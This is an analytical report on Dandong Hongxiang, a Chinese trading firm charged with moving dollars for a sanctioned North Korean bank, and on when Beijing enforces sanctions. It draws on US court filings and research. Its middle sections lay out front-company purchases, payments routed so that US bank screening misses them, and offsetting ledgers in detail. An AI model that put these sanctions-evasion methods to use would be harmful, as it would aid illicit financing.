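# China's investigation of Dandong Hongxiang and when Beijing acts against North Korea's Chinese facilitators

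## What rules govern Chinese trade with North Korea, and who enforces them?

In September 2016 police in the Chinese province of Liaoning announced an investigation, under Chinese law, of Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development Co. Ltd. (Dandong Hongxiang), a trading company in the border city of Dandong. Days later the United States unsealed criminal charges under American law that the company had moved dollars for Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation (KKBC), a North Korean bank under American and UN sanctions.

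The case raises the questions of when Beijing acts against North Korea's Chinese facilitators and whether it would act if North Korea needed Chinese help with stolen AI model weights. Facilitators are people or firms outside North Korea that buy, ship, bank or host something for it. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. To answer either question, we first need to know what the rules forbid and who applies them.

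China accounted for 98.2 percent of North Korea's trade in 2025, according to KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency (The Korea Times, *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026) reports that Chinese customs recorded $2.74 billion of trade that year and $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, a pace that would pass the pre-pandemic high of $2.79 billion. This dependence is fairly recent. Haggard and Zhang's *China-DPRK Trade* (2024) found that China, South Korea and Japan each had about a fifth of the North's trade in 2000. China's share then rose as the other two withdrew, largely over the nuclear programme.

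KOTRA's totals imply that North Korea's trade with China was roughly $3.07 billion in 2025, well above the Chinese customs figure. Crude oil may account for part of the gap, since Beijing has at times left oil out of its published statistics. Neither figure includes smuggling. Haggard and Zhang cite South Korean estimates of $209 million in smuggled coal and $581 million in smuggled refined petroleum for 2017 to 2021, and treat the official data as a lower bound.

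Dandong faces the North Korean city of Sinuiju across the Yalu River. A new road bridge between the two opened in October 2026 after standing idle for 12 years, and by late November satellite images showed dozens of heavy trucks waiting on the Chinese side. *North Korea's trade with China slumps despite new bridge opening* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that trade still fell from nearly $300 million in September to $254 million in October. Trade of this size is negligible for China as a whole, but it can provide a living for traders and factory owners in Dandong, which matters for enforcement.

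### The UN resolutions

Between 2006 and 2017 the UN Security Council adopted ten resolutions against North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. They bind every UN member. China could have vetoed any of them but voted for all ten. The early ones covered weapons, related technology and luxury goods, and later ones added financial restrictions tied to the weapons programmes. The Council began to limit ordinary commerce on a large scale only in November 2016, and by the end of 2017 the limits covered coal, seafood, textiles, fuel and labour. Haggard and Zhang point out that even then China never agreed to a full embargo.

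Whether a shipment is legal depends largely on the goods. China can lawfully export flour to North Korea and import North Korean wigs. Resolution 2397 of December 2017 bars the export of vehicles to North Korea, but recent visitors to Pyongyang told Reuters that Chinese car brands are now everywhere there. The resolution also gave all states until the end of 2019 to send home North Koreans earning income on their territory.

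The resolutions require each government to write domestic rules and apply them. They contain no penalties for trading companies. A committee of the Security Council's members, known as the 1718 Committee after the first resolution, keeps the list of sanctioned people and firms. It decides by consensus, so China can block any addition to the list.

### American sanctions and the dollar

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps its own sanctions list, and can add or remove Chinese companies without asking Beijing. In October 2026 it removed two Chinese animation businesses and a Chinese national from its North Korea list without publicly explaining why, according to *US lifts sanctions on Chinese animation studios linked to North Korean schemes* (Reddy, 2026). China does not recognise these listings. Its officials object to "long-arm jurisdiction", their term for applying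 one country's domestic law to another country's firms and citizens.

The two lists can differ for years. OFAC sanctioned KKBC in August 2009, but the UN listed it only in March 2016. During those six and a half years, a Chinese firm moving dollars for the bank risked American prosecution, while China had no UN duty to freeze the bank's assets.

American law reaches such a firm because of how dollar payments move. Suppose a company in Dandong buys $100,000 of sugar from a seller in Singapore, and they agree to settle in dollars.

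1. The buyer instructs its Chinese bank, which deducts $100,000 from the buyer's dollar balance. That balance is only a claim on the Chinese bank.
2. The Chinese bank keeps dollars of its own in a correspondent account, an account that a foreign bank holds at a US bank. It sends a message asking that US bank to pay the seller's bank, which has a correspondent account too.
3. If both accounts are at one US bank, that bank debits one and credits the other. If they are at different banks, the money passes between them through an American payment system, either the Federal Reserve's Fedwire or CHIPS, a private clearing house.
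4. The bank in Singapore sees the credit and adds $100,000 to the seller's balance.

The sugar never comes near the United States, and neither firm needs to have an American employee. But a US bank in the middle of the chain carries out the payment on US soil, and it may not provide services to anyone on OFAC's list. The bank screens the names in each message and must stop a payment in which a sanctioned party has an interest. It can screen only what the message contains, so a front company is useful for hiding who is behind a transaction. The US charges against Dandong Hongxiang rested on payments of this kind.

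That step allows US prosecutors to charge a foreigner who causes an unwitting US bank to break the sanctions. It also allows them to bring a civil forfeiture suit, a lawsuit against the money itself, which needs no criminal conviction of its owner. If the money is in a foreign bank abroad, US law lets them seize the same amount from that bank's correspondent account in the United States, leaving the bank to recover it from its customer.

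The Treasury's strongest power is over banks. It can order US banks to close a foreign bank's correspondent accounts, and since an executive order of September 2017 it can do this when the foreign bank knowingly handles significant trade with North Korea, even if no payment is in dollars. This is a secondary sanction, a US penalty on foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party even when no American is involved. A Chinese bank that lost these accounts could no longer clear dollars for any of its exporters. No North Korean customer is worth that loss, and a bank's compliance office can see this without instruction from Beijing.

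US leverage through the dollar system is limited. Barter, cash and renminbi payments between two Chinese banks do not need a US correspondent bank. The threat to cut a bank off from the dollar is also more believable against a small border bank than against one of China's largest banks, because cutting off a large bank would also hurt American companies that trade with China.

### Chinese law and the bodies that apply it

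Customs officers in Dandong apply Chinese rules, so China must first turn a UN ban into a Chinese one, usually through a ministry announcement. The Ministry of Commerce and the customs administration issued *关于执行联合国安理会2375号决议的公告* (2017) to carry out Resolution 2375. The announcement cited the Foreign Trade Law as its authority, identified banned fuels by customs code, and set the hour after which officers would stop processing the paperwork.

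China's main document on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses, is a 236-page list of items and technologies banned from export to North Korea, published on 23 September 2013. Cavazos, Hayes and von Hippel (2013) calculated in *Technical Bulletin #59 on Prohibition of Dual Use Exports to North Korea* that about 56 percent of the list concerns nuclear technology and 32 percent missiles; the rest covers chemical and biological items and a two-page supplement. According to The Peninsula's *China bans tech exports to N Korea* (2013), China had until then declined to give a full list, which made it hard for UN monitors to tell whether Beijing was carrying out the sanctions at all. In an interview with VOA, the US government's broadcaster, Shen Dingli of Fudan University in Shanghai asked why the list had not come out with the first sanctions in 2006. Beijing added lists in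 June 2016 and January 2017, each after a new UN resolution.

The Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020, gave such controls a general legal basis. Its definition of dual-use items includes technologies and services as well as goods, and its controlled items include related technical data, according to China Daily's translation, *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). The law covers transfers out of China and the supply of controlled items by Chinese citizens and firms to foreigners. Under Article 12, an exporter needs a permit even for an unlisted item if it knows, or should know, that the item could be used for weapons of mass destruction, according to *China's Export Control Law*, a summary from Germany's trade promotion agency, GTAI. Article 43 allows for criminal prosecution. Regulations that took effect in December 2024 allow the Commerce Ministry,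 with State Council approval, to ban exports of particular dual-use items to a whole country or a named firm. Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024) lists the need to implement Security Council resolutions among the grounds for control measures.

Four bodies do most of the work of applying them:

- The Commerce Ministry writes the control lists and grants or refuses export licences.
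- Customs inspects cargo at the border and has its own anti-smuggling police.
- Provincial and city police investigate other crimes, including financial ones. The Liaoning police announced the case against Dandong Hongxiang.
- The People's Bank of China, the central bank, supervises banks' checks against money laundering and instructs them to carry out UN asset freezes.

Each agency sees only part of the business. Customs sees the declared cargo and the central bank sees the payment, and a competent facilitator keeps the two from matching. Getting the agencies to combine their information takes an order from above. Cavazos and colleagues inferred that the Politburo or its Standing Committee must have approved the 2013 list, which four agencies issued together. They also expected the controls to be less effective on private companies, which do much of the border trade, than on state-owned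 ones.

Local governments have their own reasons to enforce the rules slowly. Their officials are responsible for jobs and growth, and the northeast is losing people. Daily NK, a Seoul-based outlet that relies heavily on unnamed sources inside North Korea and China, quoted the South Korean researcher Oh Gyeong-seob on a worsening shortage of factory labour in the three northeastern provinces. One of its sources said that most Dandong factories in need of cheap labour want to hire North Koreans, which Resolution 2397 forbids.

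Local interest cannot be the whole explanation, though. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) puts the number of North Koreans working in China at 20,000 to 70,000, with some 10,000 new arrivals between January 2025 and January 2026. People in those numbers pass through official border posts, which the central government runs, so it is hard to believe that Beijing does not know.

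### Who monitors compliance

From 2009, a UN Panel of Experts investigated sanctions breaches and reported to the Security Council, in later years twice a year. Its members included a Chinese and a Russian expert. The Panel could put an allegation to the Chinese government and publish the answer, which created a public UN record of what Beijing had been told and when. Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate in March 2024, with China abstaining, and the Panel ceased to exist on 30 April.

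In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to take over the task. It has published reports on North Korea's military dealings with Russia, on cybercrime and IT workers, and on overseas labour. Its evidence comes from member governments and open sources. The team notified 35 countries before it published the labour report in September 2026, and it included replies that contained substantive new information.

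That procedure resembles the Panel's, but China has no seat on the team and no obligation to answer it. Some Council members feel that the MSMT lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate, according to the *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. The objection is fair about the team's standing but weaker against its evidence, since much of the Panel's evidence also came from member states' intelligence.

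The resolutions remain in force. The 1718 Committee still exists and amended an entry on its list in November 2026, though as late as August the Council had not agreed on a chair for it. A Seoul human rights group and a British research firm reported in June 2026 that North Korea's banned coal exports had recovered, carried by a shipping network that runs through China and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026).

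### Selective enforcement

Critics often accuse Beijing of selective enforcement, which means applying a rule to some violators but not to others whose conduct is similar and known to the authorities. Good evidence of this would be two cases in which the same rule was in force, the conduct was much alike, and the authorities demonstrably knew of both (from a Panel report or a US indictment, for example), but only one led to arrests, closures or fines. One prosecution alongside many unpunished smugglers is not enough, because every customs service misses most smuggling.

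The easiest thing to date is usually when Chinese authorities learned of a company's activities. Their response is harder to date because they can warn a company or close its accounts without announcing it. An absence of news is therefore weak evidence that they did nothing, though it becomes stronger if the same company, or the same owner under a new company name, is still trading with North Korea years later.

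Such comparisons are appealing but can mislead, as the labour trade in Liaoning shows. Local authorities there cited UN sanctions when they refused a garment factory's application to bring in roughly 100 North Korean women, Daily NK reported. The same outlet reported that about 1,000 North Korean workers entered through Dandong in five days in April 2026, bound for clothing, food and seafood plants in the province. The same ban covered both groups, but both accounts rest on unnamed sources. The factory may also have lacked a permission or a patron that the others had, and the authorities may have cited the UN rule as a convenient reason to refuse.

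## How did Dandong Hongxiang move money and goods for North Korea?

Evidence against Chinese facilitators is often thin, but US prosecutors obtained Dandong Hongxiang's emails, contracts and bank records. They summarised them in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2016), a civil forfeiture suit against 25 bank accounts in China. The complaint gives only the prosecution's side, and the company and its managers are presumed innocent.

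### Ma Xiaohong and the Hongxiang group

Ma Xiaohong, the founder of Dandong Hongxiang, began trading across the Yalu in about 1996. According to *The tycoon who controls the business empire between China and North Korea*, a profile in the Vietnamese provincial newspaper Báo Nghệ An, she bought scrap in North Korea and resold it in China, then invested in a clothing factory and a gold mine in the North. Prosecutors date the company's founding to January 2000 in the forfeiture complaint and to about 2002 in a later indictment. Ma owned 80 percent of the company.

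Ma was well connected in both China and North Korea. She said publicly that her customers belonged to the North Korean elite, and the Vietnamese profile names Jang Song-thaek, Kim Jong Un's uncle by marriage, as one of her contacts. Kim had Jang executed in 2013, the same year Ma became a delegate to Liaoning's provincial people's congress. Her appointment is a sign of local standing but little evidence of whether anyone in Beijing protected her.

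Three managers ran the business with her. Zhou Jianshu, the general manager, negotiated the deals and bought most of the front companies. Hong Jinhua, Zhou's deputy, looked after dollar accounts, including some at KKBC. Luo Chuanxu, the financial manager, paid suppliers.

Dandong Hongxiang belonged to a holding company, the Liaoning Hongxiang Industrial Group, which also had a freight forwarder and a travel agency. The group's website listed six companies, according to *In China's Shadow*, a study by the American non-profit C4ADS and the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul. Two of the six, a hotel and a restaurant, were joint ventures with North Korean partners. Two had offices in the same complex as the North Korean consulate in Dandong. The group was open about these ties and advertised itself as a bridge between North Korea and the world.

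The size of the business is less certain. A company presentation put its trade at $250 million in 2010, more than 20 percent of all trade between China and North Korea. The Los Angeles Times' *To make North Korean sanctions stick, the ‘gloves are off’* and other press reports repeat that share, but it is probably too high, and the company seems to have inflated it to promote itself. It would mean that the two countries traded less than $1.25 billion in 2010, while South Korean statistics put North Korea's trade with the whole world at $7.6 billion in 2014. Customs records that C4ADS analysed show Dandong Hongxiang trading about $112 million a year with the North between 2011 and 2015. They leave out other companies in the group, so the real figure may be higher.

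### KKBC loses its dollars

KKBC is a Pyongyang bank that had a branch in Dandong. OFAC listed it on 11 August 2009 for serving two other North Korean entities, Tanchon Commercial Bank and Korea Hyoksin Trading Corporation, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Designates Financial Institution Tied to North Korea's WMD Proliferation* (2009). Both had ties to KOMID, which OFAC describes as North Korea's main arms dealer and missile exporter. The charges don't concern weapons parts, but the case is connected to weapons through KKBC's customers.

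Dandong Hongxiang dealt openly with KKBC before the listing and afterwards looked for ways to continue, including by avoiding dollars. In July 2010 the city of Dandong highlighted press reports about a pilot programme in which the company and the bank would settle trade in renminbi. This was lawful in China, since the UN did not list KKBC until 2016. The city's publicity means that local officials knew of the relationship, and were apparently pleased with it, six years before the Liaoning police announced their investigation, but it does not show that they knew about the dollar payments.

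North Korea could pay for only some of its purchases in renminbi, because some foreign sellers of bulk goods such as sugar and fertiliser wanted dollars. The first US bank to screen a dollar payment from KKBC would have stopped it.

### The front companies

Prosecutors counted at least 22 front companies: 13 in Hong Kong, four in the British Virgin Islands, two in the Seychelles, two in Britain and one in Anguilla. Dandong Hongxiang controlled one of the British companies, Blue Sea Business, by 13 August 2009, two days after OFAC sanctioned KKBC. It acquired most of the others between 2010 and 2013. Prosecutors tied only five of the 22 to particular KKBC deals and alleged that the other 17 moved dollars as part of the same money-laundering conspiracy.

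Buying such a company took little effort. In January 2011 a Hong Kong broker sent Zhou a list of 26 shelf companies, which are already registered and kept ready for sale. Zhou picked seven, chose an employee as director of each, and sent copies of identity cards. That June he went to a Panama-based law firm for more. A representative warned him that, because of international sanctions, banks would not open accounts for companies with North Korean shareholders or chief executives, and advised him to plan carefully. Two days later Zhou asked for six companies, and by 4 July he had five.

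The law firm charged 7,500 yuan (about $1,100) for each company. At that price, all 22 would have cost roughly $25,000. The firm later charged about $900 to $1,000 a year to keep each company registered.

The companies existed mostly on paper. Eleven of the 13 Hong Kong companies shared one room in a Wanchai office building, and the nameplate there was another firm's. Blue Sea's registered address was an unmarked walk-up flat in Cardiff that thousands of other companies also used. Prosecutors noted that the group's British Virgin Islands companies shared an address with a front company for Daedong Credit Bank, another sanctioned North Korean bank. That is weak evidence of a link, because incorporation agents often register many unrelated clients at one address.

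The next step was to open bank accounts. The 25 accounts in the forfeiture suit were at 12 Chinese banks, from large ones such as the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China to the small Bank of Dandong, in which Dandong Hongxiang held shares. All 12 had correspondent accounts in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019).

Until OFAC listed Dandong Hongxiang in 2016, the company's own name would have passed a US bank's screening, and it sent many dollar payments under that name. But any compliance officer who looked it up would have found that it depended on North Korean trade and would probably have asked questions. A front company such as Success Target Group, in Tortola, was less likely to raise them.

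Prosecutors argued that the network had no legitimate business purpose, which is hard to prove on its own because many Chinese exporters keep companies in Hong Kong or the Caribbean for tax and currency-control reasons. The emails are more persuasive. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that in 2013 Zhou assured a Swiss company that Dandong Hongxiang was not "in any way linked to a sanctioned North Korean person/entity". KKBC had guaranteed the contract they were discussing. Around the same time, Zhou sent the Swiss firm a document reporting that KKBC was under sanctions, so he almost certainly knew about them.

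### One purchase from order to payment

A fertiliser deal from the winter of 2011–12 shows how the parts worked together. The details come from emails, invoices and bank records that the U.S. Department of Justice cites.

1. **Order.** On 25 December 2011 Zhou offered a North Korean trading company 6,000 tons of urea, a nitrogen fertiliser. The price was $550 a ton. He wanted an unconditional 30-day guarantee from KKBC, and on 7 January he wrote that he needed the letter before 9 January.
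2. **Supply.** Zhou and Luo bought half the urea from a distributor in China and half from one in Singapore, at $425 a ton. The Chinese distributor's contract was with Fanwell, a front company in Hong Kong. The Singapore distributor's invoice named Dandong Hongxiang as the buyer and also listed the North Korean company, as a party to notify.
3. **Payment.** On 16 January 2012 Success Target Group paid the Chinese distributor $1,014,163.90 from its account at China Merchants Bank. The money went through that bank's correspondent account in the United States. On 10 February Fanwell paid the Singapore distributor $1,147,502.13, also from China Merchants Bank, through Deutsche Bank and another US bank.
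4. **Shipping.** One cargo left Qingdao on the *Pole Star 1* and the other left Dalian on the *Man Chung 1*. Both went to Nampo, the port nearest Pyongyang.
5. **Settlement.** The North Korean company paid Dandong Hongxiang about $3.29 million, $750,000 more than the urea had cost.

The two payments fall short of the contract values by $255,000 (20 percent) and $127,500 (10 percent), so Dandong Hongxiang had probably paid deposits earlier.

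KKBC sent no money through the United States in any of these steps. But its guarantee was enough to make the payments illegal under American law, because OFAC's rules count a guarantee as property in which the sanctioned party has an interest. The US banks could not see the guarantee, only a company in the British Virgin Islands paying a Chinese fertiliser distributor and a company in Hong Kong paying a company in Singapore.

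The shipping documents, by contrast, named the North Korean buyer, the port of Nampo and, for the Qingdao cargo, Dandong Hongxiang as the seller. Ma's signature stamp was on the invoices. A Chinese customs officer would have seen a lawful shipment of fertiliser by a well-known local exporter. The offence under American law would have been visible only to someone who saw the payment, the shipping documents and the guarantee letter together.

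The deal was more exposed to American law than it needed to be. The payment went from a Chinese bank customer to a distributor based in China, and it would have stayed out of the United States if the two had settled in renminbi. Dandong Hongxiang also sent dollars to its own front companies through US banks. It made 38 such transfers to Fanwell, worth $40.5 million, between July 2010 and July 2012. The money for a single purchase could therefore pass through the United States twice, first when the company funded the front and again when the front paid the supplier.

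Prosecutors interpreted the $125-a-ton mark-up as a premium for legal risk. The later indictment alleges that the defendants charged substantially more when KKBC was involved than when no sanctioned party was. But the indictment does not give the other prices, and the mark-up may have had to cover freight.

The complaint sets out two more urea deals. KKBC supported each of the three in a different way.

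| Deal | Quantity and price to the buyer | KKBC's part | Front companies that paid | Payments traced to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 17,700 tons at $405 | Its Dandong office paid Dandong Hongxiang $7.17 million | Blue Sea, Carbuncle | $3.49 million |
| 2011–12 | 6,000 tons at $550 | Guarantee letter | Success Target, Fanwell | $2.16 million |
| 2013 | 20,000 tons at $480 | Buyer's deposit at KKBC before loading | Fully Max | $3.89 million |

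The 2009 cargo sailed in June, two months before OFAC listed KKBC. The bank paid in October and November, and the front companies began paying the supplier in December. The deal was lawful when it began, but it became an alleged crime because the payments came after the listing.

North Korea's embassy in Beijing followed that deal closely, and Zhou copied its commercial counsellor into emails about the money. On 1 December 2009 the counsellor's office sent Zhou an email marked "Urgent" with papers for "CEO MA" about another contract. KKBC's Dandong office would pay $6.85 million to Dandong Hongxiang, which would take a 10 percent commission and pay a Canadian company $5.89 million for refined sugar. Prosecutors produced the contract but did not trace a payment for the sugar.

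### The ledger

KKBC still had to repay Dandong Hongxiang. Its Dandong office could do this locally, as it did in 2009. By 2015 the two were also using a dollar account that Dandong Hongxiang held at a KKBC branch in Pyongyang.

Suppose a North Korean importer needs $500,000 of urea. It deposits the money with KKBC, which credits $500,000 to Dandong Hongxiang's account in Pyongyang. Dandong Hongxiang then pays the supplier through a front company, using dollars it already holds in China. No dollars leave North Korea, and KKBC records that it owes Dandong Hongxiang $500,000. US banks handle only the payment from China to the supplier.

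The statements that prosecutors obtained fit this pattern. Deposits in the account often carried the name of a trading company or a product, such as urea, pesticides or coal, and a withdrawal of the same size frequently occurred at about the same time. The statements cover 1 May to 5 June and 1 August to 11 September 2015. In those 78 days, $11.1 million went to Dandong Hongxiang through the account, $8.3 million of it as cash withdrawals and $2.8 million as wire transfers. That pace would total around $52 million a year, though nobody knows whether those weeks were typical.

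A balance in Pyongyang is useful to a Chinese company only if the company can spend the money. The cash withdrawals were one way to do so, and buying coal was probably another. C4ADS customs data show that Dandong Hongxiang imported $360.5 million of goods from North Korea between January 2011 and September 2015 and exported $171 million to it. The company therefore owed North Korean sellers far more than North Korean buyers owed it. It could use the money due for coal to pay foreign suppliers on the North's behalf, and settle the difference in KKBC's books. Prosecutors alleged that coal revenue funded some of the forbidden purchases, but they did not trace a particular coal payment to a particular purchase.

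### How much money passed through US banks

Dandong Hongxiang moved $1.3 million through Standard Chartered, one of the banks that cleared its dollar payments, in the roughly three years before OFAC listed KKBC. From 2009 to 2015 it moved $110 million through the bank, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The 2019 indictment gives the same two sums but dates the $110 million to 2011–2014.

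Whichever dates are used, the increase is too steep to come from ordinary growth. The company claimed in a presentation that its exports to North Korea had grown by 30 percent a year, or about fivefold over six years, while its yearly dollar flow at Standard Chartered rose about fortyfold. Some of the rise may be business that moved from other banks, for which the complaint gives no earlier totals. The indictment attributes the company's growth "at least in part" to KKBC.

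Prosecutors linked about $9.5 million in supplier payments to specific KKBC-backed deals, so it would be wrong to treat all $110 million as KKBC's money. Their suit covered much more because US law allows the government to claim any property involved in money laundering, and prosecutors argued that this included the whole company. The company's accounts at seven of the 12 banks received at least $74.4 million that passed through the United States after August 2009.

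The largest recipient of the company's dollars was a Singapore distributor that sold liquor, had supplied tobacco to North Korea and had no evident connection with KKBC. Dandong Hongxiang and 14 companies it controlled sent the distributor about $132 million after August 2010, when an executive order aimed at the luxury trade took effect. American rules class cigarettes and alcohol as luxury goods. Luo's emails contained a 2013 invoice that showed the distributor selling Dandong Hongxiang more than 40,000 tons of North Korean coal. It was nearly identical to a 2008 invoice that named a different seller, and prosecutors concluded that someone had copied the old invoice to explain the payments. They used this as evidence of how the company worked, not as a basis for the forfeiture claim.

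The FinCEN Files, which give a partial view from inside the US banks, are more than 2,100 leaked reports in which banks told FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, about suspicious payments. ICIJ, the consortium of investigative journalists that organised work on the leak, cautions that the reports record compliance staff's concerns and do not necessarily show wrongdoing. NBC News found at least $174 million in transfers linked to North Korea, according to The Hill's *North Korea laundering money through US banks*, while ICIJ's *A roundup of FinCEN Files reporting from North America* puts the amount at more than $100 million. JPMorgan reported nearly $90 million between 2011 and 2013, all involving companies it had already flagged as suspicious.

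The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Launders Money Through US Banks Despite Sanctions* reports that NBC cited Dandong Hongxiang and Ma as an example. But NBC could not establish the exact period the transfers covered or whether they were complete, and none of the totals is for Dandong Hongxiang alone.

The leak suggests that such payments got through only partly because KKBC's name was hidden. A US bank that merely suspects a customer can generally file a report and let the money pass, and ICIJ found that banks often filed only after bad press or an official inquiry. JPMorgan responded that it had since put considerable resources into its controls. In the Dandong Hongxiang case, prosecutors alleged no wrongdoing by any bank, American or Chinese, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies* (2016).

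### What C4ADS and the Asan Institute found

C4ADS and the Asan Institute worked from public records and commercial data, without access to emails or bank accounts. They started with 39 ships that the UN Panel of Experts and the news site NK News had linked to North Korea. For each ship, the researchers looked up the owner and manager, then the directors of those companies, then the other companies and ships that the same people controlled. The list grew to 147 ships, 248 companies and 167 people. One of the original ships, the *Pole Star*, belonged to a Hong Kong company whose sole owner was Ma, which led the researchers to the Hongxiang group.

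They then bought customs data, which gave the total of $532 million in trade with North Korea from January 2011 to September 2015. Most of it was probably coal and other minerals, since the company imported $231.9 million of natural resources from the North in the first three of those years. The researchers also found ten ships that people in the group owned or managed. Nearly all of them sailed regularly between northern China and North Korea, and many appeared to go for long periods without a working tracking signal. One of the ships, the *Pole Star 1*, had carried the urea from Qingdao in 2012. The group could buy the goods, pay for them and deliver them on its own ships.

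Some of the connections are weaker. According to the study's summary, companies in or around the group had $300 million in dealings with sanctioned Burmese and North Korean entities. This claim comes from a Forbes article about payments from two companies of Tay Za, a Burmese tycoon under US sanctions, to five companies in Hong Kong, supposedly for diesel. Zhou owned two of the five, Fanwell and Win Trade Worldwide. The study does not show how much those two received, so the group's share could be much smaller.

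The joint ventures are better documented because they appear in Chinese company registers. In May 2009, Dandong Hongxiang set up a trading company with the Korea National Insurance Corporation, whose German branch the European Union sanctioned in 2015. Dandong Hongxiang also owned 30 percent of the Chilbosan Hotel in Shenyang, the capital of Liaoning. The Pyongyang Economic Exchange Society, a body linked to the North Korean state, held the other 70 percent.

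The hotel is well known because of reports that Bureau 121, a North Korean military hacking group, worked from it. C4ADS traces the allegation to Kim Heung-kwang, a former computer science professor who fled North Korea in 2004. Bureau 121 is said to have begun large operations in China in 2005, so his knowledge of them is presumably second-hand. The register proves that Dandong Hongxiang part-owned the building, but not who used the rooms or whether Ma knew.

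The evidence is firmer for an email service at the same address. Silibank began in 2001 as a relay that carried messages between North Korea and the outside world through servers in China, and charged by the kilobyte. Its internet domain belonged to a property company that was another joint venture between Dandong Hongxiang and the Pyongyang Economic Exchange Society. Korea Ryonha Machinery, a sanctioned firm, gave a Silibank email address as its contact. So did the president of Green Pine Association, a North Korean arms exporter, when he wrote to the Eritrean government about military support. Unlike selling fertiliser to such customers, handling their email leaves no trace in customs records.

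The study's section on dual-use goods drew the most attention. Dandong Hongxiang had advertised high-purity aluminium ingots, aluminium oxide and two tungsten compounds online, all of which could fall under US export controls. Customs records showed two shipments of aluminium oxide to North Korea, the second in September 2015. Together they were worth $253,219, about 0.15 percent of the company's recorded exports to the North. Aluminium oxide can protect gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from corrosion, but it also has many ordinary industrial uses, such as in abrasives and ceramics.

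The researchers wrote that they could not definitively identify the end user and that in many cases they had no data on individual financial transactions. They also cautioned that much of North Korea's trade was legal, so a company's appearance in the study did not imply that it had broken any law. They were unsure whether the Ma Xiaohong who owned a Shenyang ceramics firm that advertised aluminium oxide for use in spacecraft was the same woman.

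The American charges allege a conspiracy to evade sanctions and defraud the US government, a breach of sanctions, and a conspiracy to launder money. They describe purchases of sugar and fertiliser but do not mention aluminium oxide or any other nuclear-related goods. Claims that Dandong Hongxiang supplied the nuclear programme come from the study's customs data and from unnamed officials.

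## What did China and the United States do in 2016, and what came of it?

American prosecutors charged Dandong Hongxiang, Ma Xiaohong and her three managers in 2016 and indicted them in 2019, but no arrest has become public. Chinese police investigated the company and, according to press reports, detained Ma. The outcome of the Chinese case is unknown, because no charge, verdict or decision to drop it has become public.

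### New rules in the first half of 2016

North Korea carried out its fourth nuclear test on 6 January 2016. The US Congress responded with the North Korea Sanctions and Policy Enhancement Act, which President Obama signed on 18 February. The president could already sanction foreigners who helped the North's weapons programmes, but the new law required him to do so if they acted knowingly, although it allowed for waivers. The law was meant to force Beijing to penalise its own companies, according to *China announces inquiry into company trading with North Korea*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

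On 2 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 2270, with China's vote, which added KKBC to the UN sanctions list. From then on China had its own duty to freeze the assets of the bank and of anyone acting on its behalf.

In April, Beijing banned imports of North Korean coal and iron ore, and in June it banned exports of more dual-use goods, including metal alloys and laser-welding equipment, according to the Macau Daily Times' *Beijing investigating North Korean bank, report says* (2016), an Associated Press story. The coal ban exempted purchases that supported ordinary people's livelihoods, as the resolution allowed, and by September coal sales had fallen by only 12 percent, according to the Korea specialist Stephan Haggard.

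None of this visibly affected Dandong Hongxiang. The United Nations Panel of Experts later inferred from commercial websites that KKBC's office in Dandong remained active until July. In June the Commerce Ministry gave the Hongxiang group a licence to import oil products, which private companies can do only with special permission. The licence suggests that Beijing was not yet preparing a case, or that the ministry didn't know about it.

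The company could also still use dollars. According to the US Justice Department's forfeiture complaint, nearly $8 million connected to three of its front companies passed through US correspondent accounts between June and August 2016. Prosecutors tied five other front companies to particular KKBC deals, but not these three, so the money may have been unrelated to the bank.

### Two visits to Beijing

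Joseph Dickson, a magistrate judge in New Jersey, signed the criminal complaint on 3 August, and it stayed under seal until 26 September. Prosecutors commonly seal a complaint so that suspects do not flee or move their money. The delay also gave the Justice Department time to raise the matter with Beijing.

An American law enforcement official told The New York Times anonymously that U.S. officials had visited China twice. The Wall Street Journal dated one visit to August, according to a Daily NK article that Benjamin Katzeff Silberstein reproduced on the blog North Korean Economy Watch. Neither the date of the other visit nor the documents the Americans brought are public.

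Both newspapers reported that the officials accused the company of helping North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. The narrower charges that the department unsealed weeks later concerned dollar payments. The officials may have had intelligence that they could not use in court. They may also have chosen the nuclear accusation to persuade Beijing, which opposes North Korea's nuclear weapons but has never accepted OFAC's rules. Beijing could have dismissed a complaint about payments alone.

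Chinese police detained Ma at about this time. The South Korean newspaper JoongAng reported that they detained her in August and were also investigating three of her siblings, according to the Macau Daily Times. Daily NK's source said the Shenyang police arrested her in early September and that the investigation had been going on for some weeks. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither dates her detention before the American complaint.

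North Korea's fifth nuclear test, its most powerful until then, followed on 9 September. If JoongAng's date is right, the test cannot have prompted the investigation, though it may have influenced the decision to announce it.

The American official said that the two visits had forced China to act. The order of events fits that claim, but the official's department was about to announce charges, which gave the official an interest in saying so. Chinese police went ahead with the case even though Xi Jinping and Obama, meeting in Hangzhou in early September, failed to settle their dispute over an American missile defence system planned for South Korea.

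### The police statement

The Liaoning Public Security Department published its statement on a government website in the week of 12 to 18 September, though press accounts do not give the exact day. In the New York Times translation, the police wrote that they had discovered "during their work" that Dandong Hongxiang and "a relevant responsible individual" had long engaged in suspected grave economic crimes while trading. *Beijing rebuffs US charges for Chinese firm*, a China Daily article (Zhang 2016), refers instead to "executives" and adds that the police had "due evidence in place". The two versions need not conflict over the number of suspects, since Chinese nouns usually do not show whether they are singular or plural.

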